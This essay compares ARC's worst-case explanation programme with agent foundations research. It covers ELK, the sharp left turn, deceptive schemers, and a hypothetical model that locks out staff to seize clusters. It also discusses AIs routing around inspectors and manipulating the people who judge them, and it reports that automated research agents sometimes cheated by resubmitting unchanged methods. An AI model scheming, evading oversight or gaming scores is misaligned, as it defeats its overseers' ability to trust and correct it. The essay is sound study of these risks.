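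Matolcsi replied that the two cases differ over scheming. Gradient descent only needs to find a model that performs well, whether or not it is a schemer. An explainer has to describe the scheming reliably, even though this neither improves nor simplifies its account of the model's performance, while ignoring countless other facts that are equally irrelevant to performance. He couldn't see what kind of loss would produce such an explainer. This is a strong objection, because an explainer is most likely to miss the structure it is meant to find.

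Hilton, speaking personally and not for everyone at ARC, defended the more modest goal of developing a formal framework for heuristic arguments that could be applied convincingly to neural networks. Hilton thought this would very likely be useful for something even if the plans for catching deception failed, just as people would expect a complete understanding of networks by other means to be useful. Matolcsi agreed that such a framework would be exciting, but argued that it would still have to deal with facts learned from data. After discussing this with others, Hilton largely accepted the point for any realistic use in alignment, since a realistic model learns from real data, but expected the problem to become much more concrete once there was a definition of a heuristic explanation.

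By 2026, ARC had changed the plan. The returning ARC researcher who announced its aim of explaining everything about a purely computational system said in the same comment that ARC no longer seemed to need capacity allocation. For a network with a trillion parameters, an algorithm would build up a single explanation of about the same size during training, covering all the structure the network had learned. The explanation would leave out unstructured details, which the estimator would handle by running for longer. Answering a very specific question that took n bits to state might require about n extra bits of advice.

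This avoids the problem of an explainer that uses up its compute on gravity and never gets to the scheming. It also commits ARC to the much harder task of fully explaining a model's learned structure with about as much compute as it took to train the model. The commenter called the new answers bolder and easier to falsify. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond.

### Whether the programme has met its counterexample

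Under the builder-breaker method, obfuscation breaks any scheme that has to explain every possible network from its finished weights. The failure story is consistent if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, and Christiano and colleagues specified it in far more detail than most of the stories in the ELK report. It is less convincing as an account of what gradient descent would do, but ARC still treated it as a reason to change the scheme, as the method requires.

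The same story doesn't break "train and explain", because an explainer that replays the attacker's steps finds the key. To break that version, a critic would have to describe a plausible training process that produces a dangerous structure using much less computation than any explainer needs to capture it. Nobody has described one in detail. The ELK report comes close with its worry that a network might learn how proteins fold using far less computation than anyone would need to explain why. But that explanation had to make sense to people, and the explanations ARC is looking for don't have to.

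Matolcsi's objection is stronger against the plan he was criticizing. An explainer with a fixed budget could describe much of what makes a model successful but stop before reaching the model's reasons for cooperating. The estimator would then report a low risk. This scenario is consistent with itself and with known facts, and ARC had no rule for allocating effort that would exclude it, so by ARC's own standard it should count as a break. The 2026 plan is meant to fix this, and whether it works depends on the claim that Christiano gives less than even odds.

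The repaired plan arguably has yet to pass Christiano's test, though. The test requires a precise algorithm for which nobody can tell a failure story, and ARC has not specified the explainer for realistic networks or defined "mechanistic". Until it does, a critic can't work out how the plan would handle a particular schemer.

Small trained networks offer a fairer test in the meantime. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone, and that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does. Matolcsi had already suggested nearly the same test, writing that he would be extremely surprised if ARC found one method that explained several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, and that he would then have some hope that it could extend to realistic models.

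## The objection that this research avoids the hard part of alignment

Nate Soares, who helped write MIRI's agenda, would expect a method from ARC to fail when it mattered most, even if it explained many small trained networks and kept working as the networks grew. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he argued that almost nobody in the field was working on the most important technical difficulty.

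Soares's complaint is that researchers have chosen the wrong parts of alignment to work on, not that ARC's standards are too low. He considers it silly to seek provable guarantees, and would call an AI system safe if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks alignment is a normal scientific problem, of a kind people have solved before.

### The sharp left turn

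Soares expects that some team will eventually build an AI system that masters fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology without much training in its most impressive skills. He calls this change the sharp left turn. Humans similarly reached the moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. The system wouldn't have to redesign itself, since humans far surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

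He thinks the system's good behavior would then turn out to be shallow. His main evidence is human evolution, which selected our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on their genes. It gave them hunger and sexual desire, which promoted fitness well enough. But when people became able to reason about fitness, they didn't start eating and having sex for its sake, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

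Soares's explanation is that a system learns the same lessons about how to think accurately from many different tasks, and its mistakes have bad results that help correct them. Nothing comparable corrects its goals, because a system with the wrong goal can still think well. With most goals, a system that thinks well will also conclude that avoiding shutdown is useful, so greater ability works against whatever restraint the developers trained in.

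In a follow-up post about other researchers' plans, Soares applied this to eliciting latent knowledge, where a reporter is supposed to tell people what a model knows. His argument comes down to four premises:

1. At some point, an AI system's abilities will abruptly extend far beyond the situations it was trained on.
2. Its good behavior won't extend with them by default.
3. Much of the new ability may come from something other than gradient descent, and the system may start to think in new concepts.
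4. A reporter trained beforehand won't be able to translate those concepts, and the developers won't easily be able to correct the system with more gradient descent.

The conclusion is that the reporter stops working just when people need it.

For the third premise, Soares points out that much of what modern people can do is stored in their culture and textbooks, not in their genes. For the fourth, he imagines that you scan the brains of mammals as they evolve, and that you decode the visual cortex well enough to tell what an animal is picturing. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and you can't use your tools to interpret its thoughts about topology.

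Soares thinks that even a reporter that did keep up would only move the problem. To decode such an alien mind, it would have to be very capable, and it may have gone through a sharp left turn of its own. The developers would then need a reason to believe it was still honest.

### Christiano's replies

Soares wrote his criticism as a dialogue with an imagined supporter of the plan, and an ARC researcher objected in the comments that the dialogue misdescribed the plan. ARC doesn't intend to rely on asking a model whether it is being deceptive, because the model might not know. ARC accepts not understanding most of a model's thoughts, as long as people can get answers to a narrow set of questions that are enough to judge an action's consequences.

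Christiano replied at greater length. He often thinks about abilities that don't come directly from gradient descent, and gave four examples:

- A model might search internally for hypotheses or policies that work well.
- Patterns of thought that gain influence inside a model might come to dominate it, in a kind of natural selection.
- A model might reason about how to think better.
- A model might start using new algorithms that have alignment problems of their own.

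He considered search inside a network very similar to the search that gradient descent already carries out. Developers can't apply their alignment method directly to the internal search, so training has to reward the network for aligning it, and the aligned search has to be nearly as easy to learn as an unaligned one. He saw no reason why either requirement should be impossible to meet. ARC also tries to find methods that don't rely on anything particular to gradient descent, which he thought was among the hardest search algorithms to align.

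Internal natural selection looked trickier to Christiano. In his most extreme example, a large enough network might be catastrophically misaligned before any training, simply because patterns of activation compete within it. He hoped developers could capture whatever was useful about this selection by running explicit searches. He called this tough but not obviously impossible, and gave the problem low priority because it is so remote from existing systems.

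Christiano mainly hoped that a model that had been aligned so far would try to stay aligned when it chose how to think or designed new algorithms. Similarly, if people really cared about the amount of human DNA in the universe, they would try to build a culture that produced more of it. He accepted that a well-meaning model might still fail, just as well-meaning people might build dangerous AI, and that this is a real problem. He thought we should treat such a model much as we treat future generations, who may face new alignment problems of their own, and try to set it up to succeed.

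Christiano thought the claim that the reporter would stop working amounted to saying "you might not be able to solve ELK". ARC wants to keep the reporter up to date as the model changes. Its researchers usually ask how, given a good reporter before a single step of gradient descent, they could find a good one after it. Christiano wanted Soares to describe a particular computation the model might be running, so that they could discuss why the computation would stay accurate in new situations and the reporter wouldn't.

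ARC had already described a case like this. The human simulator, which reports whatever a person would believe, gives wrong answers to questions people can't check, while the predictor it reads from can stay accurate on them. This is a specific version of Soares's claim that the world corrects beliefs but not goals. The sharp left turn would suddenly increase the number of questions people can't check. So Christiano was right that the fourth premise mostly restates the problem, but because nobody had solved the problem, Soares didn't need to say more to cast doubt on the plan.

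### What each side wanted the other to make concrete

Most of the exchange was about how to do research. Christiano said that ARC finds the hardest specific difficulties it can understand and works on those. He didn't think Soares's idea of the hard part had been tested much against reality or formal reasoning yet. Christiano had spent a lot of time around MIRI and believed he understood its position better than almost anyone outside it, but he still couldn't tell what Soares thought would go wrong.

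John Wentworth, whose argument for agent foundations also rests on finding the right definitions, defended Soares. He thought Christiano was assuming that it isn't hard to find a faithful, concrete statement of the problem. If finding one is the hard part, a researcher who only works on problems that already have such a statement will fail. Wentworth also thought people should act on a pattern before they can formalize it. He compared waiting to saying we have no idea whether an updated Covid vaccine works until a large trial is finished.

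Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant giving examples of a difficulty and explaining how it makes particular approaches fail, not formalizing it. He would have accepted the sharp left turn as the name of a pattern if several plausible schemes had failed because of it, but existing schemes fail for more basic reasons. He compared Soares to someone who tells a cryptographer to stop defending against a known attack because the real difficulty is that security is hard.

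Another commenter saw a symmetry in the dispute, with Christiano complaining that Soares and Yudkowsky didn't offer concrete problems, and the two of them complaining that he didn't offer concrete solutions. Christiano disagreed because ARC was trying to write down actual algorithms, whereas he thought Soares and Yudkowsky were vague about everything. He guessed they would say he was concrete only about the parts that don't matter and had pushed all the difficulty into the parts he was still vague about. The commenter accepted that the disagreement was about what kind of concreteness is possible or desirable. Wentworth rejected the symmetry because he thought his own approach used strictly more evidence.

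Under the builder-breaker method, Christiano had the stronger argument, because a critic has to describe a particular model and explain why it becomes dangerous, and Soares hadn't done so. But the method also requires a particular algorithm to criticize. ARC was still looking for one in 2022, and in 2026 it still hasn't specified its explainer for realistic networks. Christiano's guess about what his critics would say fairly describes that gap.

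### A leap that happens outside the weights

An abrupt gain in ability wouldn't by itself defeat ARC's current plan. If the gain happens during training, an algorithm that records structure at every step could also record the structure behind the gain, provided the plan works at all. Soares's argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, that the gain comes from somewhere the developers aren't recording.

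That problem is more serious for the current plan than for the one Soares criticized. Suppose developers let a trained model work for months, writing notes that it later builds on. Its weights don't change during that time, so the training record contains nothing about what it has learned since training. An estimator could treat the model and its notes as one very long computation, but ARC's theorems for random networks assume a fixed depth, and its methods lost much of their advantage over sampling as the networks got deeper.

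In a December 2022 discussion, Christiano agreed in principle that a model with something as simple as pencil and paper can think in ways qualitatively different from anything inside the model. Such a system could deliberately disempower everyone without the model representing that fact internally. A reporter that read only the model's internal state would then be unable to report it.

Christiano answered such worries by saying that people judge a plan by its consequences, including its effects on alignment. If the danger is always that an AI system will build or join a larger system that is harder to align, someone eventually has to say what makes the larger system hard to align. This is a good answer if the people judging the plan can foresee what the larger system will do, but Soares expects them to lose that ability.

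### Evidence about the leap

Some critics reject the evolutionary analogy. Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, argues that humans' sudden rise had causes specific to evolution. Humans pass on ideas far more efficiently than other animals do, which let them accumulate knowledge for the first time. Language models already learn from that accumulated knowledge, so Pope doesn't expect a second jump of the same kind.

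Byrnes (2025) argues in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* that this leaves out most of how knowledge grows. People also have to pick out the good ideas and build on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, with no new data and nobody to mark their work. Byrnes wrote that the public models of early 2025 couldn't do this to any significant degree, and that the sharp left turn would come when AI systems could do it in every field.

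Byrnes also wrote that no AI had autonomously proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture, but warned that this might already be out of date. AI has since made rapid progress in mathematics, and in November 2026 it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This progress makes a large, fast gain in ability easier to believe. It doesn't settle Byrnes's question, because software can check a mathematical proof but not a military strategy or a theory of ethics.

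The second premise has critics too. Pope and the AI researcher Beren Millidge argue that alignment may extend further than ability, because it is usually easier to know what you want than how to get it. For example, Byrnes does not know how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. An AI that had learned this preference could apply it long before it had the relevant skills. Byrnes replies that the preference also has to survive while the system keeps changing its own ideas and options. Human preferences have not always done so in the way a designer would have expected. For instance, the drives that once led people to explore their surroundings now lead some of them to explore video games.

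Experiments on current models show that training can affect behavior far beyond the training examples. Models trained to write insecure code have begun to give harmful advice and behave deceptively in unrelated settings. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* investigates the related worry that models trained on a lot of text about misaligned AI may come to behave like the AI in those texts. Good behavior might spread in the same way, but none of these models has gone through the change that Soares describes.

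Soares said in advance that he wouldn't count good results from such models as evidence against him. He admitted that, inconveniently, most of the early evidence he expects is evidence people have already seen. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. So could seeing AI systems pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, though he could only say he hoped to recognize those levels when he saw them.

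Other researchers gave the argument less weight. Richard Ngo put perhaps 20% on Soares's view. Rohin Shah said his plans didn't engage much with the sharp left turn because he thought it unlikely. That is reasonable for someone who wants to reduce the total risk, but ARC aims to handle every plausible case, and that includes the sharp left turn if its probability is 20%.

### What the AI should aim at

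Someone could object that ARC might succeed completely and still not know what to train its models to do. People could use a perfect reporter to learn what will happen if they carry out a plan, and a perfect estimator to learn how often a model causes a catastrophe, but they couldn't use either to learn what a good future looks like.

Soares wouldn't press this objection very hard, because he thinks aiming a powerful AI system at anything is harder than deciding where to aim it. His example is the goal of turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal is simple to state and needs no moral philosophy, but he thinks we have basically no idea how to give it to a system in a way that would survive the sharp left turn. He would point the first powerful systems at limited tasks that end the period of greatest danger. Some process for working out what people value could then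 take up the larger question of where to aim AI systems.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) needs some answer, however, because its plan involves training a model against a score. Winer, writing for ARC, says it needs a mathematically well-defined function that assigns goodness scores to a model's outputs, or perhaps to states of the world. The function doesn't have to be fast enough to use in practice. But nobody has found a short set of mathematical rules that captures morality, so the best current plans defer to someone's judgment instead. The AI could defer to the user's future self, which Winer calls corrigibility. Another option is indirect normativity, in which the AI is guided by its best guess about what an idealized future version of the user would want.

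Winer favors leaving the hard questions to the user's later judgment. Until then, the AI would keep the user safe and help them learn about the world, according to their current preferences.

This gives the AI an incentive to influence the judge. Suppose an AI redesigns a town's bus routes, and its score is how the user rates the result in a year. It can raise the score by improving the buses or by making sure the user reads only favorable stories about them. The score has to reward only the improvement, which Winer calls decoupled feedback. Mechanistic anomaly detection might distinguish the two, but ARC has mostly put that work on hold.

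Winer considers this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. He suspects that ARC's tools, if they work at all, could be used to train a model toward either kind of deference. But he says ARC hasn't done the groundwork and won't be able to test such techniques for years. Few people understand both ARC's methods and the wider field well enough to work on it. He hopes to start on it seriously himself.

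Agent foundations has a more developed proposal here. Vanessa Kosoy wants an AI to infer its user's values only from the user's past actions. Because the AI can't change the past, it can't gain anything by manipulating the user. To make this precise, Kosoy needs a way to identify the user among everything that exists and determine the user's goals. She thinks an account of goals should apply to people but give no sensible answer for a rock. A theory of agency is useful for this, though it describes the user and not the trained network.

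Byrnes doubts that deference would be enough even if it worked. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses, which he thinks carries a risk far out of proportion to any benefit, and an AI that did what people wanted would help with that research. Deferring to people's later judgment helps only if they survive long enough for their judgment to improve. If the AI instead talked people out of the research, it would be relying on its own judgment, and it could use the same skill at persuasion to convince them of something false.

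The objection is strongest against the hope that ARC's work would be enough to produce a good future. It is weaker against the narrower aim of preventing a model from turning on its developers, because people can agree that a coup is a catastrophe without agreeing on what the good life is. The objection depends most on the premise that nobody can define undue influence on the user without first settling what the user should want. Nobody has shown this, but ARC has no definition that would refute it.

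### Whether a theory has to describe planning

Agent foundations researchers can also object that planning and the pursuit of goals are what make a model dangerous. It's hard to see how a theory that doesn't explain them could help anyone know what to look for.

Soares (2023) gives the best argument for this objection in *Deep Deceptiveness*. He argues that deceptiveness isn't a simple property of thoughts, which is a problem for the many people who hope to train a model not to have deceptive thoughts. If deceiving the developers would serve a model's objectives, that is a fact about the world, and a capable model is good at finding and using such facts. It may do so by combining habits of thought that are each harmless alone.

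Suppose a model that orders laboratory supplies has learned never to think about avoiding inspectors. It can still learn that orders go through fastest on Tuesdays. If that is because the careful inspector has Tuesdays off, the model has found a way around inspection without any thought that a deception detector would recognize. Developers can't train away its general habit of looking for faster routes without making the model useless.

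Soares sees two solutions. Developers could arrange things so that deception actually wouldn't serve the model's goals, or they could understand the model well enough to notice when its harmless habits start to combine in a harmful way. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes a plan that involves controlling both AI systems' motivations and their options. Limiting a system's options is one way to make deception less useful to it.

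*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* makes a related point about research on models' internals. "Deception" describes what a system intends, while an account of a network's mechanisms describes an algorithm. Researchers need to know how these two kinds of description are related before they can use a network's mechanisms to detect deception.

ARC's best reply is that it doesn't have to find deceptive thoughts, because it estimates how often the model's behavior leads to a catastrophe. The estimate includes catastrophes caused by a single deceptive thought and those caused by many individually harmless ones. Winer accepts that studying a model one neuron at a time would miss deception, since deception "lives in how the components interact". He wants to divide a model into simple pieces whose effects the estimator has no grounds to treat as correlated. If harmless habits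 combined to produce harm, they would then show up as a correlation that the estimator had to include.

When Mark Xu of ARC read a draft of *Deep Deceptiveness*, he thought its central story showed an AI failing to understand the consequences of its own actions, a problem ARC was already considering. Soares disagreed, because he thought the AI would understand the consequences well enough but wouldn't care to report them. He also thought it was hard to make an AI care about honest reporting in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable. But he didn't mean the post as a criticism of eliciting latent knowledge. He thought a worst-case solution to that problem would teach us something about the problem in his post, and he gave ARC credit for it.

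That concession means research without a theory of goals could make progress on what Soares considers a central difficulty. But ARC may still need such a theory if a trained network can't be divided into the kind of pieces Winer wants. Dividing a network this way works well for wide random networks, but ARC's researchers couldn't find enough of the connections in the trained model with 432 weights. They may have to describe some of those connections as a plan that serves a goal. The same concern applies to telling apart a schemer's reasons for cooperating and for betraying when it uses one mechanism to do both.

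ARC also still needs a detector that recognizes a catastrophe. Soares mentions a model that decides it isn't smart enough for a task and writes another AI to do it. The first model outputs only a program and may have had no deceptive thoughts. To score that output correctly, the detector has to predict what the new AI will do, and the only short prediction available may be that it will pursue a particular goal.

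MIRI's leaders have not become more optimistic about the field as a whole. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares titled their chapter on how AI companies approach alignment "An Alchemy, Not a Science". The online *Resources for Chapter 11* describes interpretability as research to read and understand AI minds. In 2022, Soares said such research would solve the hard problem only if it succeeded wildly. The tools would have to keep working after the sharp left turn and give people enough understanding to redirect the AI in the time they had left. The AI would also have to be built in a way that made redirecting it possible.

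He was not much more hopeful about theories of agency. He praised Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant for trying to tackle the hard problems, but thought that at the previous decade's rate of progress, research like theirs would take about a century to produce the understanding of minds that alignment needs. Some people inside the field now question its starting point as well. *We are confused about agency*, by someone deeply engaged in agent foundations, describes that phrase as a common sign of membership in the research culture around MIRI and expresses uncertainty about whether it's true. The phrase could still be correct, but anyone who uses it as a reason to delay AI has to show which mistakes the confusion would cause. Soares's account of how harmless thoughts combine into deception is a better attempt at that.

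## A scheme with no known counterexample compared with a theory of agents

Suppose a company has trained a model to run its computing clusters. The model passes every test in training, but it would lock out the staff and take over the machines if it concluded that nobody could stop it. The company suspects nothing and has to decide whether to deploy it.

If ARC's program had succeeded, the company might get an estimate that the model would cause a catastrophe on one input in a million, when the most it can accept is one in 10¹⁵. It wouldn't learn whether the model has goals or what they are. It would use training to lower the estimate, and keep the model off the clusters if the estimate stayed high.

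If agent foundations had succeeded, the company would learn what the model's goal is and when that goal would lead the model to take control. That explanation would be more useful than a probability in one respect, because it would also apply to situations the company hadn't thought to describe. The company could then try to give the model a different goal, or build another system from a design with a proof of alignment.

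| | Worst-case theory | Theory of agents |
|---|---|---|
| What the company would learn | How likely a catastrophe is | What the model is after, and when it would seize control |
| What has to be true of the real network | The training record contains the structure that matters, the detector recognizes a takeover, and the described inputs include ones that would trigger it | The network fits the definition of an agent, and someone can find its goal in the weights |
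| What the company would do | Train until the estimate is low enough, or not deploy | Change the goal, or build a different system |
| What a half-finished version is worth | Better estimates of accidental failures | Clearer concepts for designing tests and safety arguments |

Neither approach, if half-finished, would settle whether to deploy this model. An estimator that captured nine-tenths of a network's structure could warn developers about many accidental failures. But if the missing tenth contained the model's reason for cooperating, the company would get a low estimate of the risk and deploy the model. An unfinished theory of agents wouldn't produce an estimate, so it would be less useful but also less likely to mislead anyone.

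### How much a missing counterexample proves

ARC's estimator would be only one part of a training scheme, and the company would also need a reason to trust the whole scheme. Christiano doesn't expect a proof of safety, so that reason would rest partly on people having looked for a failure story for a few years without finding one. How strong that evidence is depends on who did the looking.

Let q be the probability, before anyone looks, that a scheme has a fatal flaw, and let d be the probability that the search would find the flaw if there is one. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the scheme is flawed becomes

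q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + 1 − q).

Nearly every proposed scheme has failed, so suppose a new scheme has a 90% chance of being flawed, and that one researcher has a 20% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. If 20 researchers search independently, the chance that they all miss an existing flaw is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If none of them finds one, the probability that the scheme is flawed falls from 90% to about 9%. If the 20 researchers think so much alike that they all miss the same things, it falls only to 88%. We therefore learn little from the number of people who have looked unless we also know how good they are and how differently they think.

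A written argument that a scheme won't fail could be stronger evidence than a long search that finds no failures. A commenter on *My research methodology* proposed a scale of standards for alignment schemes. At the bottom, a lab has a story about why its scheme works. Further up, researchers try hard to think of failures and can't find a plausible one, which is roughly Christiano's standard. At the top, researchers can also write out an argument that the scheme won't fail, using concrete premises that are each very likely to be true. Christiano agreed that this would be a further step. After looking for a failure story for a while, researchers can ask why such stories seem impossible and try to write an argument that none exist. Other people could then check the premises without having to be as good at finding flaws as everyone who searched before them.

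### What happened to trust in ciphers

People already protect most of their secrets with encryption that they trust because attempts to break it have failed. Nobody has proved that AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, is secure, but skilled attackers have been trying to break it for more than twenty years. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) describe this as best practice in cryptography, where "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them".

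On December 5, two companies announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and said the findings weren't an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Earlier attacks did fail, but this reflected what attackers could do at the time.

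Signs of this had appeared in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

Mathematicians had a similar experience that month with conjectures that had gone decades without a counterexample. *The Month AI Conquered Math* lists the 30-year-old Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture and the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture among those that turned out to be false. It also reports a judgment that brute force was "highly unlikely" to have found the AI-generated counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. If so, the AI was better at searching than the mathematicians who had looked before, and not only more persistent.

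An alignment scheme has to hold up against systems more capable than the people who checked it, so this is a bad precedent for trusting a scheme just because nobody has broken it. Alignment is also harder in some ways. Companies can replace a weak cipher, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, in the first half of 2027. A company that had lost control of its clusters might not be able to switch to another alignment scheme.

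A broken cipher is also easier to recognize. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) notes that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. Assessing a story about how a future model might fail takes judgment, and nobody can safely test the story by letting the model try to take over.

But the comparison may be too pessimistic in one respect, because gradient descent, unlike a codebreaker, isn't looking for the flaw. If only a superhuman searcher could find a flaw, training might never produce a model that triggers it. This reasoning no longer applies once training has produced a capable model that tries to defeat the scheme, because that model can look for the flaw itself. A long record without counterexamples can therefore be better evidence for a scheme that prevents such a model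 from arising than for one that only contains the model afterwards.

### When the theorem is true and the premise is unknown

No later attacker, however capable, can find a counterexample to a correctly proved theorem, but the theorem's premises may not hold for a real model. Suppose someone proves that every agent with a certain property will accept being shut down. If a company is 30% sure that its model has the property, it can be only 30% sure that the model will accept shutdown for that reason. A better proof won't raise that confidence, and more of the usual training tests won't raise it much, because a dangerous model would pass them too.

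Logical induction is an extreme case of the gap between theorems and real networks, since no finite set of measurements could show that a network meets its criterion. ARC's work has this gap too, because its theorems about random networks assume untrained weights, and every model a company would deploy has been trained. But ARC's researchers can see their assumption fail and measure how much worse their estimates become. There is no comparable way to measure how far a language model is from the ideal agents in agent foundations theorems.

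Theorists can narrow the gap by proving results that assume less. Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* gives the example of a quantilizer. A quantilizer draws plans from a trusted source, such as the plans people would ordinarily make, and picks one at random from, say, the best-looking 1%, rather than choosing the plan that looks best.

This would help with the vault, where a planner that examined a trillion plans might well choose one that fools the reporter. If one plan in a billion does so, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% will choose such a plan with probability at most

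10⁻⁹ / 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷,

or one in ten million. The calculation doesn't depend on what makes a plan bad, so it needs almost no theory of catastrophe. It does need bad plans to be rare in the source. If the source is itself a trained model that would seize control given the chance, that premise could fail, and the company still has to look inside the model.

Wentworth wants definitions that stay correct under any amount of optimization. A quantilizer's guarantee weakens as selection gets stricter, but the theory specifies how much selection is too much. Demski takes this as a reason to look for descriptions that are robust enough for a particular plan, instead of requiring every concept to withstand unlimited optimization.

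### The same game as a way to clarify concepts

Demski, a leading agent foundations researcher, thinks ARC's method of alternating between proposals and counterexamples also suits his field. He treats it as a cooperative game in which the builder and the breaker both try to map out which plans could work, and each is responsible for avoiding a different kind of mistake. A good breaker looks for counterexamples that rule out as many similar plans as possible.

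The game starts with vague plans and vague objections and becomes more formal. On this account, a fussy technical objection suggests that the plan is worth making precise, because a breaker who thought the whole plan was doomed should have given a counterexample that showed why.

The players need deconfusion because they keep running into the same unclear words. Demski lists "optimization", "agent", "values" and "beliefs". He suggests that people try the game on the whole alignment problem until they have a vague but plausible plan in English, then ask which of its terms they would have to define before they could judge it. This would give agent foundations researchers a reason to work on one concept before another and reduce the risk that they solve a subproblem in a form that fits no overall plan. A commenter added that nobody has divided alignment into even two parts that people can work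 on separately, which also limits how useful a half-finished version of either theory would be.

Demski warns against reading his sketch of the two styles as a description of the actual people. Still, ARC's history fits it quite well. After finding that the human simulator was a counterexample to one scheme after another, ARC's researchers set out to define what counts as a reason for a network's output, which is deconfusion in the ordinary sense of the word. The two camps disagree less about whether to clarify concepts than about which ones, and the game offers a way to find out which need clarifying. So far ARC has mostly got stuck on "explanation" and "mechanistic" and less often on "agent", though it still has to deal with goals when it needs to recognize a catastrophe or explain the behavior of competent people.

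The game doesn't require worst-case reasoning either. If a builder's plan assumes that at least one of several coin flips will come up heads, a breaker can object that they might all be tails. With ten coins, that happens about once in a thousand tries, which might be far too often, but with billions of coins the builder can state the assumption and continue with the plan.

### The charge that the game narrows the search

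Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, objected in the comments that the game leads people to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space". He gave hopes for worst-case robustness as an example.

Turner's example starts with a network that has learned to imitate people. Developers then reward it for approaching diamonds but not other objects. A breaker will say that the network might learn to pursue the reward signal instead of diamonds. Turner thinks this depends on which of the network's concepts the first few updates strengthen. If they strengthen its concept of a diamond, it may get the reward so reliably that it never develops a concern with the training process. He admits that this argument might fail, but says that breakers tend to conclude that simple reinforcement learning won't work when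 they should ask under what settings it would. Researchers could find the relevant concepts in a small network and see which ones training connects to behavior.

Demski replied that the builder is free to make this argument or to run the experiment. He compared the game to a search in which people explore the most promising branch and return to ones they had set aside if they get stuck. He suspected that if players treat every counterexample as final, the fault lies in how they play. Turner largely accepted this. He said he had been criticizing the game as he remembered people playing it, and that his main point was that experiments can remove some of the uncertainty.

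They still disagreed about how much experiments can show. Demski admitted to a bias against them because he didn't see how to generalize with confidence from today's networks to much more capable ones. He also thought a large enough network might contain, by chance, a part that models the training process, which training would then have to select against. Turner expected training to favor simpler patterns. Demski said a measure of simplicity that reliably filtered out such parts would basically solve deceptive alignment, but nobody had found one despite trying.

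Turner's complaint describes a real drawback. The Alignment Research Center says on its website that its method "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models", and accepts this in order to consider many ideas quickly. Missing such strategies leads people to reject good schemes rather than trust bad ones. This matters most if time is short, because a developer who has to deploy something will then choose from whatever schemes are left. Christiano thought in 2021 that there was perhaps a 50% chance that theory would produce no big insights and only empirical work would matter, and he wanted people to do theoretical and empirical work at the same time.

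### Cheap proofs and expensive judgment

AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In principle this helps both camps. Kosoy's regret bounds and Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorems are ordinary mathematics once someone has stated them. So is the question of whether a particular method can beat sampling on random transformers. Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center, describes such problems as easy to hand out, one architecture at a time, to academics who specialize in different kinds of function. AI systems could work on many of them too. He considers the problems about real-world data harder to hand out for now, because they require too much background.

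When proofs are easy to produce, the lack of a known counterexample also becomes stronger evidence. If a scheme is precise enough for a strong AI system to attack, and many different systems fail to break it, then d in the formula above is higher than if only a handful of people had tried. A scheme that is only an outline benefits much less.

Even a correct proof can be about the wrong thing. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* notes that computer-checked proofs are highly sensitive to how the theorem is formulated, and that human experts often need to check the formulation. If a computer proved that every agent of a certain kind is safe, the company would still have to determine whether its model is an agent of that kind.

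Automated alignment research already works where success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten failures in small open models, including sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained the model for about half an hour each time and improved on the ones that scored well. The best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

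For comparison, 28 experienced researchers contributed ideas and had up to eight hours each to develop them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which the researchers had proposed one. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150. Starting the agents with a human idea didn't help them.

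Chen and colleagues chose these failures because public benchmarks can measure them, unlike hard-to-supervise problems such as eliciting latent knowledge. The "deception" they reduced was a model stating under pressure what it knew to be false, which a benchmark can detect. The model running the clusters passes every test the company has, so agents working this way would have no score to improve. The agents also sometimes cheated, and Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs for behavior such as resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

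Machines are worse at deciding which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs that experienced researchers had judged confidently. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human. Guessing would score 50%, and almost all the models scored too close to that to rule out luck. With so few pairs, each score could be off by about ten points.

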